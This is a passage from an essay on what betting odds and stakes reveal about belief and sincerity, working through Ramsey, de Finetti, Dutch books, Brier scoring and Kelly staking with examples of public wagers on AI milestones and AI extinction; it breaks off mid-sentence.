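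The offer of a bet shows both the audience and the man himself how sure he is. Kant describes him as someone who hadn't considered that he might be wrong until he thought of losing ten ducats, not as someone lying about his confidence. Merle (2025), in *Kant's wager?*, therefore reads the bet as a remedy for overconfidence. Someone who declares that AI will never write a good novel may be exaggerating for effect, or may never have asked how sure they are. In the second case, the offer can lead them to withdraw or soften the claim before any money changes hands.

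Merle also points out that if everyone who is convinced would bet, then refusing shows that a person is not convinced, but accepting doesn't show that they are, since people may bet for other reasons. According to Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, the economics blogger Noah Smith once made bets with two people who each thought he was a fool to take the other side. He had arranged the two bets so that he couldn't lose, so they revealed nothing about his opinion. The inference from refusal can also fail, because some convinced people dislike risk and won't bet.

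Kant wrote in 1781 that he would bet everything he had that at least one of the planets we can see is inhabited, if any experience could settle the matter. Nobody could settle it then, so he risked nothing by making the offer. A stake puts pressure on a speaker only if the speaker expects the bet to be settled, and a bet on "human-level AI" without resolution criteria has much the same problem as Kant's.

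His way of measuring conviction also mixes up how sure the man is with how much he minds losing ten ducats, because it raises the amount of the bet while keeping the odds fixed. Suppose the man thinks he has a 60% chance of being right. At even odds he expects to gain 0.2 ducats on a one-ducat bet and 2 ducats on a ten-ducat bet, so if he cared only about the expected gain, he should prefer the larger bet. His refusal of the larger bet shows either that he has reconsidered or that ten ducats is a lot of money to him. One can measure the belief alone by keeping the amounts modest and changing the odds.

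### Belief as a price

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey discussed the "old-established way" of measuring a belief, which is to propose a bet and find the lowest odds that the person will accept. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, quote his verdict that the method is "fundamentally sound" but inexact, partly because an extra pound matters less to a rich person and partly because some people enjoy gambling and others hate it.

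Ramsey thought that the strength of a belief lies in how far a person is prepared to act on it, and that a feeling of confidence is a poor guide. In his example, which involves no money, a traveller at a crossroads thinks that one road is probably right and sees somebody across the fields who would know the way. Whether she walks over to ask depends on how long the walk is, how bad a wrong turn would be, and how sure she is already. The most time she would spend on asking therefore reveals how likely she thinks she is to be wrong. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a wrong turn would delay her by an hour. If she would spend at most ten minutes on asking, she puts the chance of being wrong at 10/60, or about 17%. If she would spend at most half an hour, she puts it at 50%.

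He then worked out a general method that replaces money with whatever the person values. Bradley, in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, reads the result as a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief. In simplified form, the method has three steps:

1. Find an event that the person doesn't care about and considers as likely as not, such as a coin landing heads. She should not mind whether she gets a week's holiday on heads and a week's work on tails, or the other way round.
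2. Find something she values exactly as much as that gamble, say three days off. If the holiday counts as 1 and the work as 0, then the three days off count as 0.5. Repeating the step gives her outcomes worth 0.25, 0.75 and so on.
3. Offer her the three days off for certain, or else the holiday if an AI milestone is reached and the work if it isn't. If she is indifferent, her degree of belief in the milestone is 0.5. If she would accept an outcome worth only 0.25 in exchange for the gamble, and no less, it is 0.25.

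The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who independently developed a similar theory, used prices to measure belief. Suppose a ticket pays 100 dollars if an AI system reaches a certain milestone by the end of 2030, and nothing otherwise. A person's degree of belief that this will happen is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, divided by 100. Someone whose price is 30 dollars has a degree of belief of 30%, which is also the implied probability of the buyer's bet.

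A bet shows exactly what someone believes only if they would take either side. Suppose a ticket pays 100 dollars if an event happens. Someone willing to buy it for 30 dollars believes the event is at least 30% likely, and if they would also sell it for 30, they believe it is exactly 30% likely. Having to take either side also discourages exaggeration, because someone who believes 30% but announces 50% must be ready to pay 50 dollars for a ticket they value at 30.

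### Prices that guarantee a loss

Ramsey and de Finetti both used bets to argue that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. If the prices someone will accept for bets break these rules, an opponent can choose a set of bets that costs that person money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book.

Suppose someone would pay 60 dollars for the ticket on the 2030 milestone and another 60 dollars for a ticket that returns 100 dollars if the milestone is missed. The opponent sells this person both tickets.

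| | Milestone reached | Milestone missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the two tickets | −$120 | −$120 |
| Payment on the "reached" ticket | $100 | $0 |
| Payment on the "missed" ticket | $0 | $100 |
| Result | −$20 | −$20 |

If they priced both tickets at 40 dollars, they would again lose 20, because the opponent would buy the pair for 80 and collect 100. Both tricks fail only if the prices add up to 100 dollars, which means the probabilities add up to one.

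This mistake is easier to make when forecasting arrival dates. A forecaster might give a 30% chance that a milestone arrives before 2030, 40% that it arrives in the 2030s and 50% that it arrives later or never. Each figure may look reasonable alone, but if the forecaster bought a ticket on each outcome at those prices, with the winning ticket paying $100, they would spend $120 and get back only $100.

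AI researchers' survey answers shift with the wording of the question, which could also expose them to a guaranteed loss if they bet on those answers. For example, a researcher might give a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 when asked for a probability, but name 2060 when asked for the year by which the chance reaches 20%. The second answer implies a chance below 20% for 2040. If the researcher traded on both answers, an opponent could buy a ticket from them for 20 dollars that pays 100 dollars if the milestone arrives by 2040, then sell it back to them for 50.

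The argument holds even though, in real life, people who notice the trick will refuse the second ticket. Together, the two tickets in the table guarantee 100 dollars, so a person who prices them at 120 has put two different values on the same thing.

Consistent prices can also be unreasonable. Someone who pays 99 dollars for the "reached" ticket and 1 dollar for the other is safe from a Dutch book, but may still be wildly wrong about AI. The Dutch book argument is only about whether a person's beliefs are consistent with each other, and only a record of outcomes can show whether they are accurate.

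### A payment that rewards honesty

De Finetti's test needs an opponent who is ready to trade. A sponsor who wants an honest number can do without one by paying according to the Brier score. Suppose the sponsor pays a forecaster 100 dollars minus 100 times the score. The forecaster believes that the event has probability *p* and reports *r*. If the event happens, the score is (1 − *r*)², and if it doesn't, the score is *r*². The expected score is therefore

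*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*pr* + *p* = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the same whatever the forecaster reports. The term (*r* − *p*)² is zero if *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise. So the expected score is lowest, and the expected payment highest, when the report equals the belief.

A forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance of happening expects to receive 84 dollars if they report 20% and 48 dollars if they report 80%, so exaggerating costs them 36 dollars on average.

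This works because the deduction is squared. If the sponsor instead deducted the plain difference between the report and the outcome, a report of 70% would cost the forecaster 30 dollars if the event happened and 70 if it didn't. A forecaster who believed 70% would then expect to receive 58 dollars for saying so, but 70 dollars for saying 100%. Forecasters would do best to report 100% for any event they thought more likely than not.

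The Brier payment is closely related to an ordinary bet. Suppose a hundred tickets each pay one dollar if the event happens, and they are priced at 1 cent, 2 cents and so on up to a dollar. Someone who thinks the event has a 20% chance should buy only the tickets that cost less than 20 cents. To look like someone who believes 80%, they must also buy the sixty tickets priced from 21 to 80 cents. They consider each of those worth 20 cents, so they expect to lose about 18 dollars on them. The Brier payment has the same effect as buying two of every ticket up to the reported probability, apart from the rounding to whole cents and an amount that the forecaster can't influence. Because it in effect offers all the odds at once, it gives a number for the forecaster's belief, while a single bet at one set of odds gives only a bound.

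However, the incentive to be honest is weak when the lie is small. Someone who believes 20% and reports 25% gives up only 25 cents out of an expected 84 dollars. A forecaster with a reason to change the figure slightly, such as a wish to agree with colleagues, will hardly notice the penalty. Larger lies cost more, but reporting 80% instead of 20% still costs only 36 dollars, which won't deter someone who gains more than that from sounding sure.

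### A tax on bullshit

Bold public predictions about AI often attract readers, investors or invitations to speak, and the speaker usually faces no penalty if they turn out to be wrong. A bet adds the risk of losing money, and someone who doesn't believe the prediction has more reason to expect that loss.

Suppose a speaker says a milestone has an 80% chance of being reached but privately believes the chance is 20%. If they bet 1,000 dollars at even odds that it will be reached, they believe they have a 0.2 probability of winning 1,000 dollars and a 0.8 probability of losing 1,000, so they expect to lose 600 dollars on average. A speaker who really believes 80% expects to gain 600. The insincere speaker will therefore take the bet only if keeping up the claim is worth more than 600 dollars to them, so accepting it gives onlookers some evidence that a speaker is sincere.

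A bet can also be too small to show what someone believes. The head of an AI company who is raising a billion dollars based on a forecast would gladly lose $600 to protect it. The stake has to be large compared with what the speaker gains from the claim, and in most public bets between wealthy people it isn't.

The odds also matter. An even bet can expose someone who thinks the claim is probably false, but not someone who thinks it slightly more likely than not and overstates their confidence. The table gives the expected result for three speakers who all say "80%".

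| Private belief | Risking $1,000 to win $1,000 | Risking $750 to win $250 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +$600 | +$50 |
| 55% | +$100 | −$200 |
| 20% | −$600 | −$550 |

At even odds, the exaggerator, who really believes the chance is 55%, is happy to bet. At three to one, the exaggerator expects to lose 200 dollars, while the sincere speaker still expects a small profit. A good test of the claim "80%" therefore uses odds at which a bettor would break even if the true chance were slightly below 80%. But a sincere speaker then has little to gain, and may decline because the bet isn't worth the trouble.

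The economist Alex Tabarrok gave the argument its best-known slogan in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). He was defending Nate Silver, who forecast elections for the New York Times. According to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*, Silver had given President Obama a 73.6% chance of re-election. The television host Joe Scarborough called him a "joke" and insisted the race was 50-50. Silver offered to bet $1,000 on Obama, with the money going to the American Red Cross, and the newspaper's public editor rebuked him for it.

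Silver could not profit personally because the money was for charity, but his offer was still evidence of what he believed. On his published forecast, he had a 26.4% chance of having to pay, for an expected cost of $264. Someone making the same offer who privately gave Obama a 20% chance would have expected to pay $800. A bet can signal belief only if an insincere person would expect to lose more than a sincere one, and it can work even if the sincere person expects to lose a little.

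The public editor worried that a bet would give Silver an interest in an Obama victory. Tabarrok replied that Silver should be willing to take either side at the odds implied by Silver's own model. He suggested that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary at those odds, choose the side at random and tell him which side only after the election. Tabarrok argued that Silver would then have a strong interest in an accurate forecast and no reason to favour either candidate.

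Choosing the side by coin flip removes the bias, but it also removes most of the incentive for accuracy. Suppose Silver had believed 60% and published 80%. A ticket paying 100 dollars on an Obama victory would then cost 80. Silver would expect to lose 20 dollars if the coin made him the buyer and gain 20 if it made him the seller. These cancel out, as they would for any forecast he published. An accurate forecast would make his results less variable, but that is a reason to be honest only if he dislikes risk. The scheme works better if a critic chooses the side. Scarborough, who thought the race was even, would have sold Silver the ticket at 80 dollars, and Silver would have expected to lose 20 because he overstated his belief.

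In *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok adds that a tax on something also reduces its supply. People who might have to bet think harder and speak more precisely, which is Kant's point about the man with the ducats. He quotes the economist Adam Ozimek, who observes that much commentary conveys an attitude without making a definite claim, and that two people negotiating a bet have to agree on one. Negotiating has this benefit no matter who wins, and even if they never end up betting.

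But a tax can also discourage useful speech. Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog with Tabarrok, fears that an obligation to bet would become a "tax upon ideas". Bryan Caplan, an economist who bets often, answers in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that it would tax false ideas. He then concedes that it would also tax thinking out loud, and finally concludes that it would tax thinking out loud and then refusing to back down after constructive criticism. The last version seems right, provided that people can withdraw a remark without disgrace. Terence Tao was guessing when he said "maybe 2050" about the Riemann hypothesis. If someone had demanded that he bet a thousand dollars on it, he might have given a proper probability, but he might just as easily have said nothing.

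### Is a belief just a willingness to bet?

Some followers of Ramsey and de Finetti have gone further and held that a degree of belief is the price at which a person would bet. In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek reject this. They imagine a Buddhist monk who has opinions about what will happen but no preferences about it. He would have no reason to bet at any price, yet he still finds some things more likely than others. They conclude that we should treat degree of belief as a basic concept rather than define it through behaviour.

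If they are right, the sure-loss argument is also weaker. It shows that a person's prices should obey the rules of probability, but we need a further argument to show that the person's beliefs should too.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson add that, even when people have ordinary preferences, the offer of a bet can change the belief it was supposed to measure. Ramsey had already noticed this, and compared it to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge that disturbs the field. In an example Rabinowicz and Eriksson take from Hájek, a person feels confident of falling asleep tonight, but betting on it might keep them awake all night, because trying to fall asleep makes it harder. The offer may also carry information. A stranger who is eager to bet that an AI system will miss a milestone next month may know something about the system, so a sensible person will revise their estimate before answering.

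Bets also fail to measure belief when the bettor controls the event. Suppose an engineer at an AI company thinks there is a 20% chance that her team will enter a mathematics competition, because entering would take a week of work. She is offered a ticket that costs 1 dollar and pays 2 dollars if the team enters. She declines, since a dollar's profit is not worth a week's work. If the ticket instead costs 10,000 dollars and pays 20,000, she buys it and persuades the team to enter. Both tickets imply a probability of 50%, and her belief before either offer was 20%. Her decision depends on the size of the prize, so it doesn't show what she believed before the offer.

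A more modest view is that betting prices measure beliefs but are not the same thing as beliefs. According to Rabinowicz and Eriksson, de Finetti wavered between the two positions. Ramsey also changed his view in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, where he stopped treating degrees of belief as psychological quantities and treated probability as a condition of consistency for people who act to get the best expected result.

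The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended the modest view by comparing bets to thermometers, which are reliable, but only within a certain range of temperatures. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that a thermometer's range is known, whereas an offer to bet could in principle carry information about any subject. This is a fair objection to a general theory of belief, but it is less serious for a particular wager on an AI milestone, because an onlooker can usually find out whether the bettor works on the system and who proposed the bet.

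We can test whether a speaker is sincere by looking for behaviour that is more common among people who believe what they say than among people who don't. This doesn't require a definition of belief or an exact measurement of it. Similarly, a doctor can use a fever as evidence of infection, although some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes.

The strength of the evidence from a bet depends on how often sincere and insincere speakers would accept it. If 80% of sincere speakers and 20% of insincere ones would take a certain bet, accepting it favours sincerity by four to one, and refusing it favours insincerity by the same ratio. But if most people dislike betting, so that only 30% of sincere speakers and 5% of insincere ones would accept, an acceptance favours sincerity by six to one, whereas a refusal favours insincerity by less than 1.4 to one, since 70% of sincere speakers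 would also refuse. This reverses Merle's reading of Kant, on which refusing the bet is conclusive and accepting it is not. A refusal becomes weaker evidence of insincerity as honest people have more reasons to turn down the bet.

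## What besides belief decides whether someone takes a bet?

The break-even calculations in the earlier examples assume that bettors get paid at once, care only about the expected amount and learn nothing from the other side's willingness to bet. Bets on AI milestones rarely meet these conditions. Each unmet condition changes the probability at which a person should accept, often by ten percentage points or more, and anyone who ignores this will misjudge what people believe from the bets they accept or refuse.

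### Delay and trust

Suppose two people each bet 1,000 dollars on whether an AI system will reach a milestone within five years, and a third party holds the money without paying interest. Either bettor could have earned 4% a year elsewhere, which would have turned 1,000 dollars into 1,000 × 1.04⁵, or about 1,217. The winner collects 2,000 dollars, so someone who gives the milestone a probability *p* should bet on it only if

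2,000*p* > 1,217

which means that *p* must be above about 61%. By the same calculation, only someone below about 39% should bet against it. A person at 60% and a person at 40% disagree quite a lot, yet both should refuse. Over ten years the limits move out to 74% and 26%.

The problem shrinks if the stakes earn something for the winner. Long Bets, a website run by the Long Now Foundation, invests the stakes and pays the winnings to the winner's chosen charity. But Gwern points out in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that the foundation keeps half of the growth and charges a 50-dollar fee. If the investments return 4%, the pot grows by about 2% a year and reaches 2,208 dollars after five years. The limits are then 55% and 45%, before the fee.

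Bettors can avoid the cost of delay by keeping their own money until the bet resolves, but then each has to trust the other to pay. The economist Scott Sumner explained on Econlib in December 2024 why he doesn't bet. He observed that he knows he would pay a stranger but doesn't know that the stranger would pay him, which puts him at a disadvantage in any such bet. If he thought the stranger would pay only 80% of the time, he would need to be about 56% sure of winning, instead of 50%, to break even on an even-odds bet (0.8*p* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is his probability of winning).

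### The size of the stake

People also dislike risk, to a degree that depends on how much of their money is at stake. A common way to model this is to assume that doubling one's wealth is as good as halving it is bad, so a bettor tries to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. The resulting rule for choosing a stake is called the Kelly criterion.

Count the bettor's present funds as 1. They stake a fraction *f* at odds of *b* to 1, so a win adds *bf* and a loss takes away *f*. If they think they will win with probability *p*, the expected logarithm of their wealth is

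*p* ln(1 + *bf*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest where its derivative with respect to *f* is zero, that is, where

*pb*/(1 + *bf*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)

Multiplying out gives *pb* − *pbf* = (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*bf*. The two terms containing *f* add up to *bf*, so *bf* = *pb* − (1 − *p*), and therefore

*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*

The believer's side of Litt's 2025 bet offered 750 dollars for a stake of 250, or odds of 3 to 1. Someone who gives that side a 50% chance of winning should stake 0.5 − 0.5/3, or a third, of everything they have. The table gives the best stake for people with 60,000 dollars.

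| Belief that the milestone is reached | Best fraction to stake at 3 to 1 | Best stake |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3% | $800 |
| 30% | 6.7% | $4,000 |
| 50% | 33.3% | $20,000 |
| 80% | 73.3% | $44,000 |

All four would gladly stake 250 dollars. That is the best stake for someone who puts the probability at 25.3%, barely above the break-even point of 25%. So a bet of that size shows whether a person's probability is above or below 25%, but gives almost no information about how far it is from 25%.

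A large fixed stake has the opposite problem. If the only bet available risked 20,000 dollars to win 60,000, a person with 60,000 dollars who follows the same rule would need to think they had at least a 37% chance of winning, even though the bet breaks even on average at 25%. Someone who put the chance at 30% would therefore accept the small bet and refuse the large one, with the same belief in both cases.

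Risk aversion can also mislead experimenters. In *Subjective Bayesian Beliefs*, Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2013) repeated a classic experiment on how people revise probabilities when they see new evidence, but controlled for risk aversion. This significantly changed the conclusions about how far people depart from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for such revisions.

Some people can't stake much because they have already risked so much elsewhere. *A bet for Samo Burja* offers 1,000 dollars against 100 that AGI will arrive within five years. Its writer had left a well-paid job in machine learning to work on AI safety, and described the lost income as a bet already made. The stake is modest, but the offer still shows strong confidence, because it breaks even only if AGI has about a 91% chance of arriving in that time.

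### When the outcome changes what money is worth

Each of these calculations treats a dollar as equally useful whether the milestone is reached or missed. Decision theorists have long known that betting can't measure beliefs without some assumption of this kind. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a foreigner who consults a local expert about an election. The expert expects one candidate to win, but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that no payment could matter to her afterwards. Money is useful to her only if he loses, so she bets on his defeat, and the foreigner wrongly concludes that she expects him to lose.

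Suppose a dollar is worth *k* times as much to someone if a milestone is reached as if it is missed. If they think the milestone has probability *p* of being reached, an even-money bet on it breaks even for them when *pk* = 1 − *p*, or *p* = 1/(1 + *k*).

| Bettor (invented) | *k* | Probability needed to bet on the milestone at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer who would lose her job | 2 | 33% |
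| Someone whom the milestone wouldn't affect | 1 | 50% |
| An investor whose AI shares would soar | 0.5 | 67% |
| Someone who expects social collapse to follow | 0.1 | 91% |
| Someone who expects human extinction to follow | 0 | no probability is high enough |

A programmer might bet on an AI milestone as insurance against losing income to AI, even if she thinks the milestone is only 40% likely. An onlooker would wrongly infer that she thinks it more likely than not.

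Remmelt's wager on a crash in the AI market is similar. Remmelt and Marcus say that Remmelt treats it as a hedge, because after a crash he would give the winnings to someone organising communities against weakened AI companies. He staked 5,000 dollars against 25,000, so he breaks even if the probability of a crash is 16.67% and money is worth the same to him either way. If he thinks a dollar would do twice as much good after a crash, the break-even probability falls to 5/55, or about 9%.

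No amount of ordinary betting data will separate *p* from *k*, since a high belief and a strong need for money produce the same choices. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, proposes a way round this. His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. Money would mean more to her if he recovered, so a direct bet on his recovery doesn't reveal how likely she thinks it is. But suppose he is in a trial in which half of the patients get a promising drug and half get a placebo, and she doesn't know which he got. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which it was, so bets about the drug can measure her beliefs. With invented numbers, the method works as follows:

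1. Offer her bets on whether he got the drug, with the stakes returned unless he recovers. Her prices show that, if he recovers, she would think it 70% likely that he got the drug.
2. Offer the same bets with the stakes returned unless he stays paralysed. Here her prices show 40%.
3. The two figures have to average out to the trial's 50%. If her overall probability of recovery is *q*, then 0.7*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.5, so *q* is one third.
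4. Her probability of recovery on the placebo is then 0.3 × ⅓ ÷ 0.5 = 20%. That is what she believed before the trial came along.

The method requires something that is linked to the outcome but doesn't matter to the bettor once the outcome is known. It doesn't work for bets on human extinction, because nobody would value a bet that paid out only after everyone had died.

### Betting on the end of the world

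People who expect AI to cause extinction can still bet if they get their money first. *Betting on bad futures* describes this idea, which the economist Garett Jones proposed in 2012. The optimist pays at once, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if the world is still there at the deadline.

In 2017, Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI outside human control would not end the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid 100 dollars up front, and Yudkowsky owes him 200, adjusted for inflation, if biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface on that date. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colburn, who received 250 dollars and will owe 500, also adjusted for inflation.

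How likely must Colburn think extinction is for this to be a good deal? Call the probability *d*, and let *r* be the yearly rate, above inflation, at which he discounts future money. With about 3.7 years to run, he breaks even when

250 = 500 × (1 − *d*)/(1 + *r*)^3.7

The same equation with 100, 200 and 13 years applies to Yudkowsky.

| Yearly discount rate | Colburn's break-even chance of doom | Yudkowsky's break-even chance of doom |
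|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | about 40% | about 6% |
| 20% | about 2% | none needed |

At 5% a year, accepting the 2026 bet takes much more pessimism than accepting the 2017 one. Caplan describes the 2017 bet as primarily a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his money in the same time without Yudkowsky. The equivalent rate for the bet with Colburn is about 21%. Someone paying more than that on a debt would gain by taking Caplan's money even if they thought extinction was impossible. Without knowing how Colburn values future money, we can't tell whether his acceptance implies that he puts the chance of extinction at 40% or 2%.

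Yudkowsky also had an unusual reason to accept the bet, unrelated to the odds and presumably half a joke. Caplan is famous for his good betting record, and the agreement required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to use that record to keep the world from ending.

Repayment is hard to guarantee in a bet of this kind, as a larger one shows. In Grilo (2024), *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, Vasco Grilo reports paying 10,000 euros to PauseAI, a group that Greg Colbourn supports (he is probably the man Caplan calls Colburn). If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, 20,000 euros plus inflation. Grilo reckoned that shares returning 5% a year would have grown by 20% over the period, so he needed to receive only 60% of what he was owed to do as well. He expected to receive about 90%.

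Colbourn considered several ways to guarantee the payment. He had heard that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable, and an escrow account would tie up his funds. A commenter pointed out that, more fundamentally, there's no point in locking up 20,000 euros you expect never to see again to get 10,000 to spend now, when you could just spend 10,000 of your own. Security that would reassure the optimist therefore removes the pessimist's reason to bet, so the two must rely on reputation.

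Colbourn accepted the bet mostly for reasons other than the odds. He thought human extinction was about 50% likely by a date slightly after the deadline, so he expected to lose a little on the bet alone. Another commenter said that Colbourn could have borrowed 10,000 euros and repaid about 15,000. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, that a euro for PauseAI in 2024 would do more than twice as much good as one in 2028, and that he wanted to show how seriously he took the danger. The bet is therefore poor evidence of the exact probability he gave to extinction, though it is good evidence that he was concerned about AI.

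### What does the other side know?

Anyone who makes a public offer to bet has to consider who will accept it. Suppose a doubter gives a milestone a 40% chance of being reached this year and offers 1,000 dollars at even odds, expecting to gain 200. The people who might accept include some who work on the system. Perhaps there is a 90% chance that somebody accepts if the milestone is about to be reached, and only a 30% chance if it isn't. Once somebody has accepted, the probability that the milestone will be reached is

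(0.4 × 0.9)/(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36/0.54 ≈ 67%

and the doubter now expects to lose 333 dollars. This is adverse selection, the tendency of an offer to attract mainly people who know something that the offerer doesn't.

Taken to its limit, the argument implies that sensible people shouldn't bet against each other at all. Aumann (1976) proved the theorem behind it in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people start with the same probabilities and then see different evidence, their new probabilities for an event must be equal if those probabilities are common knowledge. This means that each person knows both figures, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Each must treat the other's disagreement, and the other's knowledge of that disagreement, as evidence.

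Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended this reasoning to trade, and gave an example that works just as well for an AI milestone. The evidence about the milestone takes one of five forms, and both bettors agree on these probabilities:

| Evidence | Milestone reached | Milestone missed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 15% |
| C | 5% | 5% |
| D | 15% | 5% |
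| E | 5% | 20% |

Neither bettor sees which form it has taken. The believer can tell only whether it is "A or B", "C or D", or E. The doubter can tell only whether it is A, "B or C", or "D or E". Suppose it is C. The believer knows only that it is C or D, and puts the chance of success at 20/30, or two in three. The doubter knows only that it is B or C, and puts the chance of failure at two in three. Each expects to profit from an even bet, so they will make one if they think no further.

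If they do think further, the bet falls apart:

1. A doubter who saw A would refuse, since success would be 80% likely. A believer who saw E would refuse for the opposite reason.
2. A believer who saw "A or B" would realise that the doubter accepts only if it is B, where failure is three times as likely as success. So this believer refuses too.
3. A doubter who saw "D or E" would realise that the believer accepts only if it is D, where success is three times as likely as failure. This doubter also refuses.
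4. That leaves only C, where success and failure are equally likely. Neither side can expect a profit, and if they dislike risk even slightly, they won't bet.

Milgrom and Stokey note that the economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

People often bet on AI, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail. The theorem assumes that the bettors agree on how to interpret new evidence and have already made every trade that their earlier differences of opinion would justify. It also assumes that they have no other reason to bet, such as insurance, and that it is common knowledge that each finds the bet acceptable. Disagreements about AI often break the first two conditions, because people start from very different views of how technology develops and few have bet on those views.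 A bet can also go ahead simply because one side never considered why the other was so willing to bet.

The theorem also matters for refusals. LessWrong, an online forum with a culture of betting, advises people to either accept a proposed bet or revise their belief until the bet no longer looks profitable, though it allows for exceptions. Someone who gives a milestone a 70% chance in the morning and later turns down a bet from an engineer at the company concerned may have sincerely moved to 50% because of the offer, so the refusal doesn't show that the 70% was insincere.

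### Hedges, status and the case against betting

In 2013 these difficulties led to a dispute among economics bloggers. In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, Smith (2013) describes two bets he had arranged so that he couldn't lose. He bet the economist Brad DeLong, at 50 to 1, that US inflation would go above 5% by July 2015. Taken alone, this bet would suggest that he put the chance above about 2%. But he also bet against high inflation with Patrick Chovanec, giving him only 25 to 1. The stakes were pizza dinners. If inflation went above 5%, Smith would win 50 dinners from DeLong and owe Chovanec 25. Otherwise he would lose one to DeLong and win one from Chovanec.

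Smith argued that the risk of a bet depends on everything else the bettor owns. Someone with cash in the bank loses buying power when prices rise, so they may bet on inflation just to protect themselves. Smith admitted that he also had non-financial reasons for betting. He wanted to publicise how low inflation was and get material for his blog, and he liked the pizza. Tyler Cowen had said more bluntly that portfolios reveal beliefs, while bets reveal "personality traits and public posturing".

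Caplan replied in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that ordinary people don't think this way. Most hardly ever change their investments, and Cowen has followed the same simple financial strategy for years while constantly changing his mind. Caplan argued that people deal with one question at a time, so the best way to learn what someone thinks about inflation is to make them focus on it, as a bet does. Alex Tabarrok added on Marginal Revolution that a portfolio could reveal all of a person's beliefs only if trading were free and there were an asset for every possible future. He said that bets reveal beliefs "usually but not necessarily". In *Some points on betting*, Dourado thought that everyone now accepted Smith's point about single bets and Cowen's point that much of what people own can't be traded.

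For AI milestones, Caplan's reply is convincing when bettors have little else at stake. A retired teacher who bets 100 dollars on an AI winning an olympiad medal is probably not hedging. The reply is less convincing for the people whose forecasts get the most attention, since many of them hold shares in AI companies or have built careers on a particular view of the technology. A hedge can also be emotional. A commenter under *Bets do not necessarily reveal beliefs*, a discussion of Smith's post, recalls that Stephen Hawking bet against the existence of black holes. If they existed, he would be too proud of his work on them to mind losing, and if they didn't, winning would comfort him a little.

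Status works in a similar way to money. Suppose that the attention from a public bet is worth 300 dollars to someone who stakes 1,000 at even odds. They break even when

1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) + 300 = 0

which gives *p* = 35%. An onlooker who assumes that they believe at least 50% would be wrong by up to fifteen points. The value of attention doesn't grow in proportion to the stake, so raising the stake to 10,000 dollars would bring the break-even point back to 48.5%, provided the bettor can afford it. Betting in private and announcing the bet only after it resolves would also help, although a bettor who expects to win could still look forward to the applause.

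One commenter on Grilo's bet with Colbourn objected to bets that lose money on average but bring enough publicity to make up for it, because readers will take them for statements of probability. The objection is fair if the bettor hides this motive, but Colbourn stated his openly, so readers can adjust for it.

### What does a refusal show?

The most prominent refusal in the AI debate was a silence. In 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry (not the Marcus who bet with Remmelt), challenged him to a bet of 100,000 dollars. As Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, recount, the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the sum, and other supporters raised the pool to 500,000. To count as AGI, an AI system would have to do at least three of these five things:

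- watch a film and explain accurately who the characters are and what drives them
- read a novel and answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Musk had not replied by 3 June 2022, when Wadhwa and Marcus published their account. They wrote that he should take the bet if he believed his prediction, and otherwise admit that his pronouncements were off-the-cuff hunches.

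The sum was "chump change" for Musk, as they acknowledged, so fear of losing it can't explain his silence. But winning it would have meant just as little to him, and a billionaire who gets many challenges has no reason to answer each one. If such people ignore 95% of challenges when they are sincere about their predictions and 99% when they aren't, Musk's silence is very weak evidence of insincerity, favouring it by only 99 to 95.

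The delay before the payout would have mattered too. The co-founder of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet on the foundation's website. With money returning 4% elsewhere and the foundation keeping half of the growth, an even bet lasting until the end of 2029 would have been worth taking only for someone who saw at least about a 58% chance of winning. Someone who thought AGI only slightly more likely than not by then should have declined.

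Grilo drew a similar conclusion about people who expect superintelligent AI within a few years. He offered to bet 10,000 dollars, at January 2025 prices, that a Metaculus question on superintelligent AI would not resolve by the end of 2028, with payment due in January 2029 if he won. After approaching some prominent people without success, he wrote that the more likely explanation was that they didn't really believe in such short timelines.

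The people who discussed his offer gave other reasons:

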